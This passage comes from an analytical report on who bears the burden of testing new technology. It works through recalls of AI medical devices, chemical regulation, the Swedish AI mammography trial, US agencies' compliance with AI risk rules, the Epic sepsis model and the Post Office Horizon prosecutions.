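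*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared from 2008 to 2023, nearly twice the rate for AI devices. The share of AI devices recalled may eventually rise, because many are only a few years old and Lee and colleagues had little follow-up for those cleared after 2022.

A newer study makes the link between validation and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. It was 7.2% for the 180 devices whose public record didn't make clear whether a study existed.

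Much of the gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. They estimated that a typical radiology device combining software with hardware had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Where the study information was missing, the adjusted risk was 1.39 times as high, with a likely range of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no true effect. Product type was a better predictor of recall. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone programs. A recall of a device containing AI counts as an AI recall even if the fault is in the hardware, such as a loose cable in a scanner.

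The causes of the recalls are more informative than the rates. The problem that affected the most recalled devices was that people didn't operate them as their makers expected. A test on stored scans can't reveal this problem because no clinician uses the product during the test. Both studies also miss faults that nobody notices, since these don't lead to recalls, and no adjustment can correct for this. If a program misses slightly more tumours than a radiologist would, a hospital may never connect the missed tumours with the software, and the device won't be recalled for them.

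### Chemicals with and without data

The contrast in burdens is sharpest for industrial chemicals. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling the about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without testing them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could require tests only by issuing a formal rule. To do so, it had to show that existing data were insufficient to judge the chemical. It also had to show either that companies produced the chemical in large amounts and people had substantial exposure to it, or that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, so for many chemicals it needed evidence of danger before it could require tests.

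By 2005 the EPA had used its power to require testing on fewer than 200 chemicals, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test results. Restricting a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent a decade preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, one of the best-documented causes of cancer in industry, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not justified it well enough.

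The European Union reversed the burden in 2007 with a regulation called REACH, which includes an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information on its hazards, with more information required for larger volumes. The same requirement applied to substances already on the market, with deadlines from 2010 to 2018. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency.

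The US rule led to required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals in its first three decades, while the EU rule led to files on more than 21,000 in about one decade. These figures overstate the difference in actual testing, because companies could register a substance without testing it. Many filled gaps with results for a similar substance, much as a device maker points to a predicate. For small volumes, the EU rule often requires little health data. German authorities found that roughly a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals fell short of the requirements. In the US, companies had also volunteered data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals from the late 1990s, partly to head off tougher rules. Even after generous allowance for all this, the EU rule produced several times as much information, and nothing else about the two economies explains a gap that large.

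The records do not show how much harm was avoided. Companies don't recall solvents as they do pacemakers, and a cancer that appears 30 years after exposure seldom has a single identifiable cause. The case for REACH therefore rests on the data it produced and on what regulators did with them. REACH also cost money and led to tests on laboratory animals. A firm that sold a few tonnes of a harmless substance might stop selling it rather than pay to register it, a loss of the kind that Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts when research is expensive.

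Congress moved partway towards the European position in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must decide on the safety of each new chemical before a company may produce it. It must also review older chemicals in order of priority. These stay on sale while they await review, so companies can still sell most of what was on the market in 1976 until the EPA finds a reason to stop them.

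### The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography

Few AI tools have been tested nearly as thoroughly as new drugs. The best-known exception is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

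Enrolment began in April 2021, and the researchers published several planned analyses as the data came in. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim safety check on the first 80,033 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the later cancer detection figures for the whole group. The final analysis, published in January 2026, counted "interval cancers", which doctors find between screenings, including tumours that the earlier screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the rates of these cancers.

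| Result, per 1,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, interim analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The AI procedure also cut radiologists' reading work by 44% without a significant increase in false alarms.

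This is deep testing by every measure used so far. The participants were ordinary women attending routine screening, AI was compared with the existing procedure, and the interim check could have shown a reason to stop. The trial was also slow, with almost five years between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. More money could not have shortened this much, because researchers have to wait two years to see which cancers appear between screenings. Even then, there were about 82 of these interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The trial was large enough to show that AI was not meaningfully worse on that measure but too small to show that it was better.

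At the trial's rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would have found about 140 more cancers each year if it had used AI instead of waiting for the final results. The harm to health from waiting was probably smaller than that number suggests. Interval cancers fell by only about 21 per 100,000 women, so many of the extra cancers were ones that the next screening would have caught, or that grew too slowly ever to cause harm. Where radiologists are scarce, the extra work of reading scans without AI may have been the larger loss.

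Many breast screening programmes went ahead with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from two of them. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Germany has a shortage of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A study of 463,094 women there found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Britain chose to run its own trial with nearly 700,000 women, which the government announced in 2025.

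The early adopters in Germany and Denmark got results that agree with the Swedish trial's, so they seem to have chosen well in this case. Their data alone could not have shown this. German radiologists chose when to use the software and may have used it on different kinds of scan. The Danish figures compare two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The Swedish trial is a reason to trust the German and Danish results, but someone had to wait for its findings before that evidence existed.

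Waiting has another drawback that drug companies don't face, because software changes while a drug's molecule stays the same. The trial tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that insists on the version from the trial would be using the weaker product, while one that installs the update is relying on a test with stored images. Repeating a five-year trial for every release is impossible, but comparing versions on stored scans and then checking interval cancers as they appear would cost far less and would catch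 an update that made the program much worse.

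## Audits and surveys of testing in US agencies and hospitals

The Swedish researchers who tested a mammography program published their method, the number of women included and the results. Few institutions disclose that much about the AI they use, so outsiders have to rely on inventories, auditors' reports and surveys. US civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, and many hospitals report theirs in an annual survey. These self-reported records can show that a required test is missing, but they are weak evidence that a reported test was adequate.

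### What M-25-21 requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rule for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It requires agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit it. An official who wants to delay an ordinary office tool is therefore arguing against government policy.

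For "high-impact" uses, the burden moves to the adopter. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, detecting fraud in government benefits and screening job applicants. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules.

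Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool, train its operators, keep people in charge of it and let those it affects appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements for tools already in use or stop using them.

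This places a burden on the adopter, but OMB largely left agencies to decide how demanding it is. The memorandum sets no minimum number of test cases or maximum error rate. The independent reviewer reads the assessment but does not have to repeat the test. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but may sign despite any objections.

### Three ways out

An agency can avoid some or all of these requirements in three ways.

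| Way out | What the agency must show | Who decides | What it excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that a listed use is not high-impact | In writing, that the use does not meet the definition | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | Every high-impact requirement |
| Waiver | That a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The chief AI officer personally | Only the requirements named |
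| Pilot exemption | That the trial is limited in scale and duration | The chief AI officer | Every requirement, except where applying it is practicable |

Agencies must publish a summary of each finding and each waiver. The chief AI officer must also report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A waiver takes more work than a finding and excuses less, so an agency that wants to skip a test has good reason to look for a finding first. All three routes still leave more of a record than the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board is required to leave.

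Agencies need some exemption for pilots, because they can't learn how staff use a tool until some of them use it. But OMB does not define "limited", and a pilot with no end date can become ordinary use without the required tests.

The memorandum replaced M-24-10, a similar one that the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", where the new memorandum has one. Agencies had to comply with M-24-10 by 1 December 2024 or ask for an extension by mid-October, according to Biometric Update.

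The narrower wording of the 2025 rules matters more than their new label. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that the 2024 rules covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2025 list presumes a use to be high-impact only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is also the main test in the definition. An official who thinks a tool is one input among several can argue that the presumption never applied. For example, a program that sorts tips clearly influences which ones investigators read first, but they can say they based any decision on the tip itself.

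### Before and after the deadline

Agencies were far from compliance when they published their 2025 inventories of AI uses, mostly in early 2026. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact ones. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. FedScoop reported that the FBI had nine such uses and had not completed any of the requirements for them.

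One of the unfinished cases was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that agents had been using it since May 2025. By January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the impact assessment, set up monitoring or established an appeal process.

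After the federal AI risk management deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers and updated inventories varied widely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
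| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Reported one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
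| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

The rule had some effect. Veterans Affairs (VA) withdrew four tools at about the time it would have had to document their safeguards. The inventory doesn't show whether those tools had failed a test or had never been tested, but either is a reason to stop using them. The departments that reported nothing new included two of the government's main law enforcement departments, whose tools can contribute to arrests.

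Waivers were rare. In late 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that most of the 20 compliance plans it located described a waiver process, but no agency said it had approved a waiver. FedScoop found one in April. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had labelled the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. The missing information and the relabelling suggest that waivers were rare because agencies had easier ways to avoid the requirements, rather than because they were meeting them in full.

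Homeland Security published its update in late July, almost four months after it was due. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguards and reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely a migrant was to abscond. It gave no reason, so the new rules may or may not have prompted the retirement.

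Other changes removed information from the inventory. Customs and Border Protection relabelled a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no justification and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard fields too, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The inventory contained nothing to show that the tool was still a limited trial after ten months in operation, though it may have been. The Justice Department had still not published an update by August, according to FedScoop.

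An agency can also leave a tool off its inventory, and a presumption has little force if nobody outside the office knows the tool exists. GAO found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026 and reported no high-impact uses. In September the agency's inspector general identified an unlisted pilot that searched pandemic loans for fraud. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list expressly includes fraud detection.

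### Reclassification as a way round the presumption

Agencies have often rebutted the presumption. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses without a risk label in 2024 had one in 2025.

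The share of AI uses labelled high-impact also varies between departments far more than their work would explain. High-impact uses made up 59% of the VA's inventory and 36% of Justice's, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact and determined that another 13 were presumed high-impact but were not. One planned HHS tool would "do the first cut at scoring" essays from nursing scholarship applicants, but the department did not list it even as presumed high-impact. Homeland Security's January inventory had 51 high-impact uses and 46 that the department presumed high-impact but determined were not.

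Some of these findings are surely right. The same HHS inventory describes a tool that extracts details about separated parents from free text so that staff can see what is missing. Staff who then phone to ask for a missing birth date are not relying on the AI to decide anything. But the tool can still cause harm if it drops a parent's name and nobody checks the original text. The published reasons are often only a sentence or two long, which is too short for a reader to judge whether a finding was careful or merely convenient.

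The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has since given agencies a template for such findings. It wants AI to speed up a hiring process that takes 87 days on average, and complained in a blog post that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact label. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum of 27 August, advises that several common uses are generally not high-impact. They include screening résumés and summarising candidates, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on that review. The AI's output is then not a principal basis for the decision.

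Under OPM's conditions, the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output or restate its reasons without checking them against the application. The agency must also establish the tool's accuracy through sampling, which restores a form of testing. OPM reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit a tool.

Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the reasoning about résumés. He told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on who gets hired without being subject to the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal*, 2026). OMB's memorandum supports his objection, since it counts risks from AI whether the AI makes a decision or "merely informs" it.

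As with the summaries that judges must check against the originals, officials save time by reading less, which also weakens the case for the exemption. The exemption therefore depends on how carefully busy people check the AI's output, which an agency can learn only by measuring it. They may not check carefully enough. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

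### What a completed field leaves out

The VA's 90 completed entries are the best compliance record among the large users of AI, but they don't show how thoroughly the department tested. A 300-case pilot would probably miss a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000, and a 3,000-case test would probably find it, but an agency could report either as completed pre-deployment testing. An agency could also accurately report testing as complete if the vendor had run the agency's test data and returned the results, which OMB allows when the agency lacks access to the model.

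OMB could ask agencies to use the same spreadsheet to list the details that determine how thorough a test was, such as the number of test cases and the result that would have stopped deployment. Publishing these details would take some work. Law enforcement agencies might reasonably withhold some that would help people evade a tool, but agencies have much less reason for secrecy about a program that reviews colonoscopies.

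The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) compared two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with an ambient AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes. The VA had labelled the scribe as high-impact, which triggered testing, monitoring and other safeguards. It had not given the chat tools that label, although it provided both for work with patient information.

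Clinicians were also using the chat tools to write clinical notes. Staff had shared 135 prompts, or written instructions for the AI, through an internal app. The inspector general classed 79 as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for checking the output. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

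The VA's inspector general cited research on AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. Reviewers judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The research tested a different system, so the VA's rate could be higher or lower. The VA did not know its own rate because it had not evaluated the prompts or their output.

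The VA also would not have learned of a problem from the patients affected. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspector general found none that mentioned AI. This was not evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which notes an AI had drafted. After the review began, the VA agreed to add a category and to develop rules for testing chat tools in clinical use, with a target date of April 2027.

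A VA leader told the inspector general that the guidance in M-25-21 was to minimise bureaucratic oversight and push risk management down "to the lowest reasonable level", which is a fair reading of the half that promotes adoption. The other half would have required testing here, but only if someone had first recognised that staff were using a general office tool for clinical work. An agency that labels a tool when it buys it will miss this kind of change unless it later checks how people use it.

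The inspector general's staff used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, checked its output against the originals, and concluded that their use was not high-impact. That seems right, and it shows why the "principal basis" test is hard to replace, since software that is a convenience in one office can cause medical errors in another.

Other federal audits have mostly examined policies instead of tests. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and found that the guidance fully addressed two. In another review, GAO found that four agencies, including the VA and the Defense Department, were not collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to write into a contract. GAO did not set out to measure how often an agency's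 AI was wrong in either audit.

### What hospitals report about their own checks

Most American hospitals don't have to publish an inventory because they aren't federal agencies. The best national evidence on their testing comes from a survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals for 2023. About 65% used predictive models, most often to forecast how a patient's condition would develop. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their records software.

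Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. The rest might have relied on a vendor's results from other hospitals. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had more money, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

A later federal analysis of the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, found higher figures for 2024. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% reported evaluating models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of the increase is probably real, since the model card rule was about to take effect and hospital associations had begun to publish advice. But the two analyses may not count partial evaluation in the same way, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

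Neither figure measures how thorough the checking was. A hospital that compared a year of predictions with patients' outcomes could give the same answer as one that looked through a vendor's dashboard. The person who fills in the survey may also not know what each department did. Hospitals have a mild incentive to overstate how much they check, so the share that report no checking is probably the more reliable number.

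### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of what can happen without local checks is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which hours matter. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, developed the model behind the alert from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Hospitals with Epic's software could switch it on without buying anything else.

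Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model before any independent team had published a large test of it. Epic treated the model's details as proprietary, and the FDA had not reviewed it. No rule required hospitals to use the model, but it was convenient and came from a supplier they trusted. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2021 that Epic also rewarded health systems for adopting features including its algorithms, in a scheme worth up to $1 million to some of them.

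In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The results below are for a score within the range Epic recommended for alerts.

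| Measure | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Stays that would trigger an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 (12%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases the model caught that clinicians had not treated in time | 183 (7%) |

The researchers also calculated the chance that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63% at Michigan. The last row of the table may matter most to a hospital, because an alert has little value if the doctor has already started antibiotics.

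Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical approach and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before switching the model on. This objection is partly valid, because a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But tuning the threshold cannot improve the 63%, since that figure covers every possible threshold. Epic was also making hospitals responsible for testing, and two years later about four in ten hospitals that used predictive models had not reported any local check of accuracy.

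Such a check would have taken little effort. Michigan had roughly 3,700 stays a month, of which about 240 involved sepsis. That is enough cases to estimate the share the model caught to within about 6 percentage points. One month of old records was enough to show that the model missed most cases, without using it on any patients. The fault was common and easy to detect, but it stayed hidden because few hospitals had looked and published what they found.

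Later work explains part of the gap. The model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A test that includes the later predictions therefore credits the model with detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

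Performance also varied by place and time. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and got figures from 55% to 73%, with the worst results where sepsis was most common. Michigan had switched off its alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused many false alarms. A successful test in 2019 would not have covered the new patient mix, so the hospital also needed someone to monitor the alerts who had the authority to stop them.

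In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and not for others. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial covered 598 patients at one hospital, where a pharmacist also responded to the alerts, so the pharmacist's involvement may have contributed as much to the benefit as the model's score. A hospital that had refused the model because of the Michigan study could have missed a similar gain.

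Nobody has established how many patients the weak alerts harmed. Clinicians were still looking for sepsis themselves, so they may have caught cases the alerts missed. No one recorded how much time the false alarms took up.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. This moves testing to before deployment, but hospitals can still skip it. In 2024, the FDA authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, made by another company.

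## The English presumption that computers work, and the Post Office prosecutions

A hospital that doubted Epic's sepsis alert could check it against a month of its own records, but someone accused of theft based on a computer's figures often can't do this because the accuser controls the records. English law used to address this by requiring the prosecutor to show that the computer worked. It reversed that burden in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Almost twenty years passed before a court found that Horizon was unreliable.

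### Section 69 and its repeal

Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* imposed an adopter's burden that had to be met afresh in each case. A computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault could not have affected the document's accuracy.

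The courts let prosecutors satisfy section 69 with little evidence. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. LCCSA's *T v Ipswich Youth Court* (1998) summarises a ruling that an IT security manager would have been a good witness. The witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do and be able to say that it was doing it, which requires much less knowledge than identifying its faults. A signed certificate could also be enough, though knowingly signing a false one was a crime. But section 69 sometimes defeated a prosecution. In *R v Cochrane* (1993), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because no witness could testify that the mainframe behind a building society's cash machine was working properly.

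The Law Commission's *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a consultation paper from the body that advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repealing section 69. Its final report in 1997 gave several reasons:

- Most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in entering data, which section 69 did little to catch.
- Computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify fully.
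- A party relying on someone else's printout often could not speak for the computer that produced it.
- An expert witness could rely on computer output that the court could not admit directly, which made little sense.

The Commission also foresaw that a defendant might know too little about a machine to challenge it. It said courts should not expect more evidence than someone in the defendant's position could produce, so very little might be enough.

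In *The Law Commission and section 69*, Christie (2023) checked the works the Commission had cited and concluded that it had misunderstood or misrepresented them. Two of the three main experts confirmed to him that it had misrepresented their views. The Commission's practical complaints about section 69 don't depend on those experts, but its case for presuming that computers are reliable is much weaker without them.

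Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the convicted sub-postmasters, says Parliament repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The Post Office (1995) told the Commission that the section was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". But it was replying to a paper that already proposed repeal, so it supported the idea rather than originating it. The government accepted the Commission's report in December 1998, partly because the changes would let courts admit more evidence (Hansard, 1998).

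Section 60 of the 1999 Act then repealed section 69 without replacing it. The official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* explain that courts would now presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it might not have been. If there was such evidence, the party relying on the computer would have to prove that it was working. BCS's *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (2024) traces this rebuttable presumption to older cases about "mechanical instruments". People can usually tell when a clock has stopped or a speedometer is broken, but faulty software can produce a wrong total that looks just like a right one.

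### What a sub-postmaster had to show

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a count came to less, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt. Some who could neither explain nor pay the shortfall signed accounts stating that the cash was there, because otherwise they could not keep trading. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft.

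The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It still had to prove dishonesty beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption covered only the accuracy of Horizon's figure, but where nobody could trace any stolen money, the case rested mostly on that figure.

To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon might have gone wrong at their branch during the weeks in question, but had little access to the records that might have provided it.

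| Record | What it might show | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch printouts and accounts | That a shortfall existed, but seldom why | The branch, which a suspended sub-postmaster could no longer enter freely |
| Detailed audit data | Duplicated, missing or altered transactions | Fujitsu, which supplied it at the Post Office's request |
| Known error log and incident reports | The same fault at other branches | Fujitsu |
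| Records of remote access | Changes that Fujitsu staff had made to a branch's data | Fujitsu |

Horizon's overall accuracy was a poor guide to the cases the Post Office prosecuted, because investigators looked only at branches with a shortfall. Yet the Post Office usually defended Horizon by saying that it handled huge numbers of transactions correctly. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in 1 set of accounts in 10,000. The system is then right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, reports that the Post Office used Horizon evidence to prosecute 736 people over almost 15 years, or about 49 a year. Even with that accuracy, false shortfalls could account for more than a quarter of the prosecutions.

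Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was better able than most defendants to challenge the computer evidence at her 2010 trial because she had a computer expert. He received only part of the data he wanted, and judges refused to halt the case over the missing material. A Fujitsu engineer defended the system. The Law Commission had expected courts to ask little of a defendant who could not inspect the system, but the jury convicted Misra of theft despite her expert's doubts. Arbuthnot told the Lords that she went to prison eight weeks pregnant, on her son's tenth birthday.

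### How the faults came to light

According to Elkington (2024), more than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. This total is higher than the number the Post Office prosecuted because other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), also prosecuted people using Horizon evidence.

The faults came to light in a civil case that about 550 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office, with money from a commercial funder. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error records, though the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the known error log. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor was better but still had a significant number of bugs. He also found that both versions could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's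 data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. The £46 million gives some idea of what it cost to rebut the presumption properly, and is far more than a defendant charged with stealing £20,000 could have raised.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It upheld the other three because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without examining each one. The Act probably cleared some people who had stolen, which ministers accepted in order to clear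 the innocent quickly.

### Whether the presumption caused the convictions

According to The Justice Gap, the 1999 change in the law enabled the Post Office to prosecute. A journalist writing for Post Office Scandal knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption (*Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). If nobody did, judges weren't citing it to reject good challenges. The presumption could still have mattered, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a computer works has no reason to raise the subject.

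The Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions because of the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. A 1996 statute already required prosecutors to disclose material that might undermine their case. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer from Misra's trial had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, but the appellants' lawyers did not see that advice until late 2020. If the Post Office had obeyed the disclosure rules, many defendants would have had enough evidence to rebut the presumption. The Post Office also went well beyond what the presumption allows. The court observed that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss that the defendant had to disprove.

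The failures of disclosure probably did more harm than the presumption, but the presumption made them more damaging. A prosecutor who withheld the error log and said nothing about reliability won on that point by default. Under section 69, the prosecutor would have needed someone to state that Horizon was working, and the defence could have questioned that person.

Many sub-postmasters never reached that stage because they pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Rules of evidence don't apply directly to a guilty plea, but a lawyer advising a client on how to plead will consider who would have to prove what at trial. The presumption may have had its largest effect on these decisions, though nobody knows how many people would have pleaded not guilty under section 69.

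### Whether section 69 would have exposed the faults

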